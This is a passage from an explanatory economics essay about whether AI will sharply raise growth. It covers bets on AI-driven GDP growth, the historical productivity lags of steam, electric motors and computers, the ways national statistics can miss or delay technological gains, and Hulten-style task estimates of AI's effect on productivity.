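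The Manifold question is less strict about data than the American bet. Figures from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or another highly credible institution can settle it, so it can still be settled if one institution stops publishing. The question's author may exclude figures that seem unreliable. But measured world growth depends on whether statisticians add up countries' output at market exchange rates or adjust for what money buys in each country, so one source could report 29 per cent and another 31. The question would then resolve to "yes" unless its author rejected the higher figure.

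Manifold's traders put the chance of fast growth at 45 per cent. Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* has the same threshold and nearly the same deadline, but its 37 forecasters gave fast growth only about 16 per cent. Both figures are at least a year old. I trust the lower one more, because a trader who thinks 45 per cent is too high may have to tie up play money until 2043 to profit.

### What these criteria still miss

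Neither bet requires AI to have caused the growth. American output grew by 17 to 19 per cent in each year from 1941 to 1943, as the country mobilised for war. That was enough to pass a test of 15 per cent growth in output per person, and another mobilisation might pass it again.

Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* (2025) does require AI to be the cause. Its notes suggest leaving the question unresolved if people dispute AI's role, but say that nothing else could plausibly raise GDP so much. Yet Ireland's GDP grew by about 25 per cent in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. If an AI company moved the intellectual property in its models the same way, people could argue for years about whether the growth was "due to AI".

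Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether world GDP will grow by 30 per cent in any of the 15 years after human-level AI is developed. This avoids a dispute about whether AI caused the growth, but forecasters must then agree on when human-level AI arrived. For a bet, choosing a large economy and a high threshold seems a better way to guard against growth from other causes than adding a clause that AI must be the cause.

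GDP may also miss some of AI's benefits, as Moll and Imas note. Holden Karnofsky and Caplan tried to allow for this in a later bet, which Caplan describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year to the end of 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Output is defined "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so goods that autonomous AI systems built in outer space would count even if no government recorded them. Fourfold growth in 20 years needs an average of only 7.2 per cent a year, so a long boom without a spectacular year could also meet the threshold. Caplan himself decides what is plausible. That may work between two people who trust each other, but strangers would need a more independent judge.

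A single number for output can also miss large changes in employment. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a wager with many conditions, some of which are listed on Manifold. DeBoer would win only if the American economy still looked normal in February 2029. Unemployment could be no higher than 18 per cent, no broad occupational category could have lost half its jobs, and GDP had to be between 30 per cent below and 35 per cent above its starting level. Conditions like these can detect mass unemployment even if output grows normally, but a financial crisis or a pandemic could also break one of them.

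A catastrophe might stop the statistics from being published. An arbiter can replace a missing data series, but not a government that has collapsed or a loser who can no longer pay. Karnofsky's bet covers part of this risk. He wins if output halves, and Caplan has named substitutes to declare a winner if Caplan dies. Caplan's bet with Barnett is instead cancelled if either of them dies before it is settled.

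## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

The bet of August 2026 gives AI a little over seven years to raise American output sharply. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all took longer than that to have their largest effect on productivity, and economists who expect AI to be slow often cite them as evidence. The economist Paul David made the comparison famous. Companies in the 1980s were buying computers in large numbers while productivity grew slowly, and David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, argued that electricity had gone through a similar delay. (A dynamo is a machine that generates electric current.)

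### From one shaft to many motors

A typical American factory in 1880 had a single source of power, either a water wheel or a steam engine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how the power reached the machines. The engine turned iron or steel shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work could stop throughout the factory.

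Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first drove machinery with it a year later. Factories changed very little at first. In the 1890s the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put electric motors in its basement next to the steam engines they replaced, and one of these motors drove 1,200 looms. The mill could get its power from a dam upriver, but its shafts and belts stayed where they were.

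Engineers then began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, ran 43 motors this way in the early 1890s. A manager could stop one workshop without stopping the rest, and workshops no longer had to line up with a central shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, was common until after the First World War. It was replaced by unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and there were no shafts between machines.

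Cheaper energy was a small part of the benefit. Group drive typically cut a factory's use of coal by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel or electricity made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so the saving was at most 0.75 per cent of total cost. Manufacturers benefited far more from unit drive, which let them put machines wherever was best for production. Materials could move directly from one step to the next, and removing the overhead belts made room for cranes and better lighting. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

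Engineers knew this in 1901, but most factories waited another twenty years, partly because few owners would scrap an engine and shafts that still worked. Unit drive therefore usually came with a new building. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-storey structure laid out in the order of the work.

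Equipment and power supply also held factories back. Toolmakers designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range to individual motors. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's maximum load. In 1909 factories still generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, which small firms often couldn't afford to do. By 1919 utilities supplied 57 per cent. David and Wright add that utilities' inflation-adjusted prices fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917.

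The table, which uses Devine's figures, shows how late the gain came.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 1.4% a year | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% a year | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% a year | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% a year | 75 |

Only 3 per cent of homes had electric light at the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work. In the two decades after 1899, electric motors' share of factory power rose from almost nothing to more than half, yet output per hour grew no faster than before. In the 1920s, factory output rose by 64 per cent while total hours of work fell slightly.

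The last column suggests that the conversion was expensive. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, explains that factories with group drive often kept their old engines and belts alongside the new motors, so capital grew faster than output. (Economists call a dip of this kind before a later rise the productivity J-curve.)

### How much of the surge came from electricity?

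David and Wright estimate that TFP in American manufacturing grew 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919, 5.3 per cent from 1919 to 1929, and just under 2 per cent from 1929 to 1937. Growth sped up in the 1920s in 13 of the 14 main industrial groups, and they take this as a sign of a common cause rather than a run of lucky inventions in a few industries.

But they don't think electricity was the only cause shared across industries. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and Congress then kept it low by law. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Higher wages would have pushed every industry to economise on labour, so we can't tell from the breadth of the surge how much was due to motors and how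 much to wages. The war may also have postponed investment in new factories, in which case part of the growth of the 1920s was catching up.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites work by David and by Bakker and colleagues that attributes between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's TFP growth in the 1920s to electrification, or 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points a year. If manufacturing made up about a quarter of the American economy, electrification added only 0.3 to 0.7 points a year to economy-wide growth, before counting any gains outside factories.

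Those estimates rely on totals for whole industries, because the government's records of individual factories from this period no longer exist. Damron instead collected state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. He compared changes in mills that electrified with changes over the same years in mills that did not. This removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as a better site, but a new manager who bought motors and made other improvements at the same time could still distort the result. Electrification raised a mill's output per worker by about 10 per cent and its TFP by about 9 per cent.

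The gain in TFP is nearly as large as the gain in labour productivity, so extra machinery can explain little of it. Damron infers that mills gained mainly by reorganising. The reports don't describe how mills arranged their machines, but mills that ran entirely on electricity were more productive than those that also kept steam or water power, as one would expect if reorganisation mattered. This comparison is weaker evidence because it doesn't adjust for lasting differences between mills, and the best-run mills may have been more likely to electrify fully.

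A gain of 9 per cent is also small beside the national surge. The share of these mills that used electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent in 21 years. If each new user gained 9 per cent, the average mill gained about 7 per cent over that period, or 0.3 per cent a year. American manufacturing as a whole gained 5.3 per cent a year, or 68 per cent in ten years. Cotton mills may not have been typical, and the calculation leaves out both new factories and later redesigns of old ones that already had motors. But if electricity did cause a large part of the surge, most of its contribution must have come from those two sources, and little from the first purchase of a motor.

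Electricity's effect on productivity also varied widely abroad. According to David and Wright, manufacturing TFP in Japan grew by 4.3 per cent a year in the 1920s, about twice as fast as in the decades before and after. In Britain it grew by only 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before the First World War, although British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electricity by the end of the 1930s. Knowing how widely a technology has spread is therefore not enough to predict how much it will raise productivity.

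### Steam

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 British steam engines supplied only as much power as water wheels did. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker:

| Period | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
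| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

He uses growth accounting, the method behind the TFP formula. It multiplies the growth of steam capital per worker by the share of national income that this capital earned, and then adds the effect of improvements in the technology itself. Railways, the largest part of the peak, show how this works. Between 1850 and 1870 railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 per cent a year and earned 2.1 per cent of national income. TFP on the railways grew by 3.5 per cent a year, and the industry's output was worth 4 per cent of the national total. So:

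railways' contribution = (0.021 × 5.9) + (0.04 × 3.5) = 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26 points a year

Engines in mines and factories added another 0.12. More than two thirds of steam's peak contribution therefore came from railways, which barely existed sixty years after Watt's patent.

This delay was mostly a wait for a better engine and had little to do with factory redesign. Devine notes that manufacturers who switched from water to steam kept the same shafts and much the same layout. A unit of steam power in a Lancashire textile mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water was cheaper for many users. The cost of steam power fell to £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, as boilers became strong enough for high pressure and engines burned much less coal.

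Crafts doesn't count indirect benefits, such as the growth of trade by steamship. He expects that including them would strengthen his conclusion about timing, because most of them also came after 1850. This counts against using the Industrial Revolution as an example of a sudden technological shock. Between 1780 and 1831, the period most people have in mind, British TFP grew by about 0.3 per cent a year, and steam contributed very little to that growth.

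### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Kishtainy, 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*). *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that American output per hour grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, but by only 1.2 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997.

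Slow growth overall doesn't prove that computers contributed nothing. Crafts reworks estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American business outside farming, covering computers, software and telecommunications equipment together:

| Period | Growth in output per hour | Points from computing and telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36% a year | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54% a year | 0.87 |
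| 1996–2001 | 2.43% a year | 1.79 |

Around the time of Solow's remark, computers already accounted for half of the growth in output per hour and contributed more than steam ever had. Growth was slow because everything else contributed so little. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts suggests that the true paradox is why economists expected more from computers sooner. His comparison slightly overstates computers' contribution relative to steam's, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and he had no such prices for steam engines. He thinks the adjustment adds roughly 0.2 percentage points, too little to change the ranking.

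The revival after 1995 faded in the mid-2000s, when growth in output per hour fell back to about 1.5 per cent a year, Syverson's baseline for the more recent rise. Nine years at the faster rate would have left output per hour about 8 per cent higher than nine years at the early-1990s rate. The revival therefore raised the level of output per hour but not its long-run growth rate.

### Have the lags become shorter?

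The next table sets the three technologies side by side.

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (United States) | Computers (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention or first sale | 1769, Watt's patent | 1882, Edison sells power | About 1970, the microprocessor |
| Half of eventual use | 1830s, by share of all power | About 1919, by share of factory power | About 2000, by share of homes |
| Peak contribution to growth | 1850–1870 | 1919–1929 | 1996–2001 |
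| Years from start to peak period | 81 | 37 | About 26 |
| Size of peak, points a year | 0.38 | About 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.79 |

On these dates, each lag is shorter than the one before, and each effect is about as large or larger. But the lags depend heavily on the starting date. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, ETHW's *How They Won the Market* dates the first marketable electric drives to the mid-1800s, and engineers completed the first electronic computers in the 1940s. Measured from these earlier dates, the lags still shorten but are much longer, at roughly 140, 70 and 50 years. Combining Edison's date for electricity with the 1940s for computers would make the lag appear to have grown.

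"Half of eventual use" is an equally ambiguous measure. Steam supplied half of British power in the 1830s, but total steam power kept growing and reached half of its 1907 level only around 1890. Most of the effect on growth came between the 1830s and 1890. The figures for the size of the peak are not strictly comparable either, because the one for electricity is a rough conversion from a manufacturing figure and omits much of the benefit of investment in electrical equipment.

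Broader evidence also points to shorter lags. In a 2010 paper, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner. They measured when a technology arrived in a country, which can be long before most firms there use it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explained much of the difference in their incomes in the twentieth century. So technologies now arrive faster, but we can't assume that intensive use has sped up as much.

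### Is AI like electricity?

Several obstacles that delayed electric motors hardly apply to AI. In Damron's data for industries other than textiles, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant were more likely to electrify, because there was no grid to carry power further. Corporations were more likely to electrify than individual owners, mostly because they had more capital. Offices already have computers and an internet connection, and can rent AI by the month. Data centres need new power stations, but one data centre can serve customers all over the world.

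AI might also supply the kind of expertise that manufacturers lacked in the 1900s, when few engineers knew how to lay out an electric factory. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend its customers motors and do the engineering work for free, to sell more electricity. An AI company has the same motive to help its customers, and if its systems can rewrite old software and redesign a firm's procedures, it could help thousands of firms at once. This possibility is part of the reason Sarma and colleagues doubt that long lags are inevitable.

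Japan's electrification also gives some reason to expect a fast transition to AI. David and Wright report that by 1930 Japanese factories were more electrified than American ones, even though the technology came from abroad. Many small Japanese workshops had never owned a steam engine, so they had no old equipment to protect. New companies that organise around AI from the start would be in a similar position.

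But most of electricity's benefit seems to have depended on redesigning factories, and a fast internet connection doesn't reorganise a company. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the Taftville mill. In *The Dynamo & the Computer*, David describes an extra difficulty with computers. Old factories eventually wore out, which forced their owners to choose a new design. A company's records and procedures don't wear out, so it can keep an outdated system indefinitely.

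Laws and negotiations can take longer than engineering. The Gradient points out that drivers still operate trains on the London Underground, although the technology to replace them fully or partly has existed for decades. In the bookkeeping example, firms also had to wait for the tax office. A more capable system could draft the new rules in an afternoon, but a legislature would still have to pass them, and its voters would include the people who might lose their jobs.

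I expect AI to raise productivity sooner than electricity did, because firms can skip the long wait for a grid, cheap power and compatible machines. It is much harder to say how far AI can shorten the time organisations take to redesign their work. That might depend on competition. If new firms built around AI can quickly take customers from old ones, as in online retail or software, the old firms' slowness matters less. In hospitals, schools and public administration, new organisations can rarely replace old ones so fast.

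### What a forecaster can take from the record

Past lags give only a rough estimate of the delay for AI. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the computer's lag of 26 years would put AI's peak contribution at around 2048, and electricity's lag of 37 years would put it at around 2059. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives 2038 and 2049. These dates are for the largest effect, and smaller ones can appear much earlier. Computers provided half of the growth in American output per hour in the two decades after the microprocessor was introduced.

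If AI resembles these earlier technologies, their record also suggests how much it might raise productivity growth. Computing's contribution to growth in output per hour rose by 0.92 percentage points between the early and late 1990s, and growth itself rose by 0.89 points. This increase is a better guide than computing's full contribution of 1.79 points, because today's growth rate already includes a contribution from computers. A similar increase would raise growth from 1.5 per cent to about 2.4 per cent, far below the 5 per cent or more implied by the threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose.

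None of the three cases is evidence about a technology that replaces labour in general. Electric motors took over carrying materials and transmitting power, and people did the rest. Damron finds that electrifying a cotton mill did not significantly change the number of workers, but raised the pay of the best-paid men by about 4.5 per cent and left the lowest wages unchanged. Some technologies did destroy whole occupations. Kishtainy describes the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, many of whom survived on collapsing wages, but adds that new tasks later created work for engineers, telephone operators and eventually software designers.

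In growth accounting, the amount a type of capital adds to productivity growth is its own growth relative to hours worked, multiplied by its share of income. Steam, electricity and computers each earned only a small share. In the late 1990s computing and telecoms capital grew by about 16 per cent a year relative to hours worked but earned only 6.3 per cent of income, so it added 1.0 percentage point a year to productivity growth (0.063 × 16). If AI systems and robots could do most kinds of work, they might earn 40 per cent of income, much of it at the expense of wages. The same 16 per cent growth would then add 6.4 points a year.

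The 40 per cent figure is an assumption, and machines' share of income may never reach it. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below one, that share could fall as machines become cheaper and more plentiful. We can't tell from the histories of steam, electricity and computers whether the share will reach 40 per cent or fall, because most income continued to go to human labour in all three cases.

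## Why can economic statistics miss or delay the effect of a technology?

Electric motors were slow to raise factory output mainly because owners first had to rebuild their factories. Statistics can add a further delay, or miss a benefit altogether, because GDP values products by what buyers pay, not by how much good they do. Statistics can also show growth before a technology has made anyone more productive.

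### Better and free products

Suppose a family replaces its 60-watt bulbs with 9-watt bulbs that give the same light, while the price of electricity rises by 50 per cent. An electricity price index would show that rise, but the electricity for an hour of light now costs the family 78 per cent less (1.5 × 9 ÷ 60 = 0.225). Statisticians who looked only at electricity would record an 85 per cent fall in the family's consumption, although its rooms are as bright as before.

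William Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the price of a fixed amount of light from oil lamps and candles to modern bulbs. He found that a conventional index would have overstated the rise in that price since 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand. Light is an extreme case, but statisticians will have to adjust AI's prices for quality, as they already do for computers. If a chatbot still costs $20 a month next year but can do twice as much, its measured real output won't change unless somebody adjusts the price. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, in *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP*, say that government agencies would probably need private data to make these adjustments, because they don't yet collect prices specifically for AI products.

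Free products are even harder to measure. When free maps on a phone replace a $15 road atlas, spending falls by $15 even though the driver gets better directions. GDP has never included consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) tried to measure it by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up a service. The median answer for a year without search engines was about $17,500. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and Oh valued the gains from free internet services at a little over $100 billion a year, or about $320 per person. The second figure covers only new gains, which explains part of the difference, but the estimates are too far apart to support a precise correction to GDP.

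### Progress in something already cheap

When a product becomes much cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it, and further progress in it then adds less to total output. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a model in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Suppose bookkeeping starts at 10 per cent of all spending and nothing else changes in cost. With that elasticity:

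total output = 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × √cost of bookkeeping)²

The table shows what happens if AI cuts the cost tenfold three times.

| Cost of bookkeeping | Share of spending | Gain in total output from the latest cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | |
| 1/10 | 3.4% | 15% |
| 1/100 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.35% | 1.5% |

Making bookkeeping completely free would add only another 0.7 per cent. That small figure is accurate, because once accounts cost next to nothing, making them even cheaper benefits people little. But an engineer could then see costs fall tenfold every year while GDP gained less each time. With an elasticity above one, each cut would instead add more than the last. Published estimates of this elasticity fall on both sides of one, according to Korinek and colleagues.

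### Work at home

A couple who used to pay an accountant $300 for their tax return now prepare it with a free chatbot. They may spend the $300 on something else, but preparing their return no longer adds to GDP, because national accounts leave out unpaid work at home, such as cooking and childcare. BEA's *Household Production Economic Statistics* estimates the value of that work separately.

This gap could matter a good deal for AI. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing on home devices and found that households that adopted generative AI spent substantially more time on leisure sites, while their time on productive digital tasks didn't change. These households used ChatGPT mostly for productive tasks. Stanford (2026) reports the study's estimate that people became 76 to 176 per cent more efficient at digital chores such as job hunting and travel planning. The researchers inferred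 this from how households divided their time, using a standard economic model, rather than by timing the chores, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction.

### Reorganisation that nobody records

Staff who spend a month learning a new system produce less that month. What they learn will be useful for years, but national accounts don't record it as investment the way they record a new machine. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how official figures understate productivity growth while firms build up this hidden capital, and overstate it later, when the capital raises output.

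A hypothetical firm has a fixed workforce and equipment, and could make 100 units of output a year before AI. AI raises the amount it can make by another 2 units each year. The firm also diverts some staff time to reorganising, and each unit of output it gives up this way adds 0.25 units to output in every later year. In year 2, it could make 104 units, plus 1 from the first year's reorganising, but it gives up 8 and sells 97.

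| Year | Output given up to reorganise | Output sold | Measured TFP growth | True TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 4 | 98 | −2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 97 | −1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 107 | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 111.5 | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 113.5 | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Most of the jump in measured productivity in year 3 happens because staff go back to their ordinary work, and another part is the return on capital that nobody recorded. An observer would be wrong to conclude in year 2 that AI had made the firm less productive, or in year 3 that it had revolutionized the economy.

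The dip before electricity's surge came at least partly from duplicated equipment, which statisticians did count as capital. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official level when hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software is included. If that gap had built up evenly over 25 years, official figures would have understated TFP growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year.

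The J-curve also makes it easy to excuse weak productivity growth. Growth would be weak if firms were investing heavily in reorganisation, but also if they had bought a technology that did little for them. Anyone who explains weak figures this way should be able to point to the hidden investment, such as the hours staff spend on training and redesigning their work.

### Data centres and imported chips

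*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes data centres as the backbone of AI in the national accounts. If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, paying $40 million to American builders and suppliers and $60 million to a foreign chipmaker, investment rises by $100 million. Statisticians then subtract the $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million.

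Subtracting imports in the GDP calculation only removes foreign production that is also counted in investment or firms' stocks, but people often misread the subtraction as a loss. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports an analysts' estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026, but the same equipment also adds to investment or stocks. If the company in the example had cancelled its order for chips, imports and investment would both have been $60 million lower, and GDP would have been the same. Ovide (2026), in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth*, reports that estimates of AI spending's share of American growth in 2025 ranged from half or more to almost nothing, partly because of confusion and disagreement over imports.

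The investment figure may be too low. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that official methods probably miss some spending by the five companies responsible for most of the construction.

Once a data centre is running, its services don't necessarily add to GDP either. If a law firm pays $1,000 for AI and still bills its clients $10,000 for the same work, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1,000 and the law firm's falls by $1,000. GDP grows only when the firm uses the time it saves to take on more clients, or when staff it no longer needs find other work. A household's AI subscription does count directly, as consumption.

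### What would have happened without AI?

A year-on-year change in growth can misstate AI's effect because other influences on growth change too. Suppose the economy grows by 2.5 per cent in a year when AI is spreading, up from 2 per cent the year before. If an ageing population would otherwise have cut growth to 1.5 per cent, AI added a full percentage point rather than half a point. If a tax cut would have raised growth to 2.5 per cent anyway, AI added nothing. Nobody can observe the economy without AI, so economists have to estimate it. Korinek and colleagues state all their results as differences from a modelled economy without AI.

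AI's effect on the American economy of 2025 and 2026 is especially hard to isolate because other changes arrived during the AI boom. *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026) lists new tariffs, lower immigration and tax cuts that encourage investment. The tax cuts rewarded companies for building data centres, so part of the AI investment may be an effect of policy. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI.

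AI's direct contribution to investment differs from its effect on growth because data centres draw workers and materials away from other uses. Some of the electricians who wire a data centre would otherwise have wired houses. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, which makes computers more expensive for every other firm. To find the net effect, economists would have to subtract the houses and computers that people would otherwise have built or bought.

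Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, as Damron did with electrified cotton mills, removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as interest rates. But it can misstate the effect on the whole economy. If adopters grow by 10 per cent by taking customers from equally large rivals, which shrink by 10 per cent, the comparison shows a 20-point gap although total output hasn't changed. If rivals instead copy the adopters' best ideas without buying any AI, both groups improve and the comparison understates the effect.

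### How much could the statistics be missing?

The dispute over the American productivity slowdown after 2004 suggests a limit to how much statistics can miss. As the revival of the late 1990s faded, growth in output per hour fell from 2.8 to 1.3 per cent a year, although smartphones and social networks were spreading. Some economists suspected that the slowdown was largely an illusion because the statistics missed the value of these products. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion (15 per cent) higher, or $8,400 per American. Unmeasured benefits would have had to grow by that much since 2004 to explain the whole slowdown.

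Syverson found several reasons to doubt this. Productivity growth also slowed in 29 of the 30 countries for which he had data, and it slowed no more in countries with more broadband or larger digital industries. Most estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet came to less than 5 per cent of the missing $2.7 trillion. The largest was still only $842 billion. He based it on a method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, counting the time people spend online and valuing every hour of leisure at the average wage after tax. And if the missing output belonged to the digital industries, their real output would have grown almost fivefold in 11 years, whereas official statistics show growth of 64 per cent.

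The later answers about search engines do not necessarily contradict him, even though $17,500 is twice the missing amount per person. Americans already had search engines in 2004, and only an increase in unmeasured value since then could explain the slowdown. Official statistics can miss a lot of value every year and still measure the change in growth correctly, if they miss a similar proportion each year.

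His argument applies well to claims that AI is already causing enormous growth that the statistics don't show. If AI added 10 percentage points to true growth and official figures included none of it, a $30 trillion economy would be missing $3 trillion after one year, or about $8,600 per person, which would be hard to overlook. A hidden gain of half a point would be $150 billion, or about $430 per person, and free chatbots and time saved at home could plausibly be worth that much. So the statistics could miss the beginning of AI's effect, but they are unlikely to miss explosive growth for long.

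One of Syverson's objections is weaker for AI. He doubted that digital industries could have grown several times faster than official figures showed, but Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate much faster growth than that for AI. They estimate that the American AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025, before any correction for prices, and that its quality-adjusted output grew by roughly 2,600 per cent a year, a 27-fold increase. If AI averaged 0.6 per cent of GDP over a year, a standard formula would give 2 extra percentage points of national growth (0.006 × ln 27 = 0.02), about as much as the whole American economy usually grows in a year. Americans are unlikely to have gained that much from AI in one year. The estimate combines larger data centres, more efficient chips and better algorithms, and 27 times as much AI by this measure need not be worth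 27 times as much to its users.

### Plans to measure AI

Highfill and colleagues point out that BEA's product tables have separate categories for three types of powered circular saw blade but none for AI. They propose a satellite account, which is a set of statistics on one activity, drawn from across the national accounts. BEA already publishes such accounts for outdoor recreation and the digital economy. For AI, it would have to estimate what share of chipmaking, software, computer services and research belongs in the account, and official data can't yet separate AI chips from others. It would also have to decide whether to include data centre construction. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to start on such accounts now.

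BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of 2026. They may be labelled "super intelligence", because BEA is replacing "artificial intelligence" with that term in its publications, following a presidential order of September 2026.

These statistics will cover the production of AI, but a large AI industry could exist without doing much for its customers. To learn how AI is used, the Economic Innovation Group recommends expanding existing government surveys and combining the government's administrative records. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) collect public indicators in the order they expect them to change, from AI's abilities and costs, to firms' investment and adoption, to productivity and employment. None of this would capture the couple's tax return. BEA plans to keep updating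 its household statistics, which would be the natural place to record what AI does for people at home.

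## How do economists estimate AI's effect over the next five to ten years?

To estimate AI's effect over the next five to ten years, economists usually start with individual tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer's complaint. They estimate how many tasks AI will perform and how much it will save on each, then add up the savings. The results range from almost no effect to growth of 15 per cent a year, though most come from much the same formula.

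### Adding up the savings

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In its simplest form:

rise in TFP = affected tasks' share of total spending × average fall in their cost

Suppose bookkeeping takes 2 per cent of all spending and AI makes it 30 per cent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.6 per cent fewer inputs (0.02 × 0.3), so TFP rises by about 0.6 per cent. It makes no difference whether AI does the books alone or helps a bookkeeper, as long as the saving is the same.

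Hulten's formula is accurate only for small changes, because it uses the share of spending from before the change. If bookkeeping took 10 per cent of spending and became 10 per cent cheaper, the formula would give a gain of 1 per cent. The true gain would be 1.0 per cent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 1.1 per cent with an elasticity of 2. If bookkeeping became 90 per cent cheaper, the formula would give a gain of 9 per cent, but the true gain would be 15 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 90 per cent with an elasticity of 2.

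### Two estimates from the same formula

The best-known low estimate comes from a paper that first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies four numbers:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

One estimate multiplies four numbers. The first is the share of American GDP that comes from tasks AI could speed up substantially, which economists call exposed tasks. The second is the share of those tasks for which AI would be cheaper than paying people. Multiplying these two gives the share of the economy's tasks for which firms use AI, 4.6 per cent. The third number is the average saving in labour costs, and the fourth is labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks. Multiplying these gives the average saving on each task, 14.4 per cent. After ten years, total factor productivity is about 0.7 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, which adds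 only 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with higher inputs and estimate 6.8 per cent over ten years, so AI would add about as much each year as Acemoglu expects in a decade. The table uses the inputs listed in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column of the table changes one of Acemoglu's inputs at a time.

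| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year total with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth giving to AI | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
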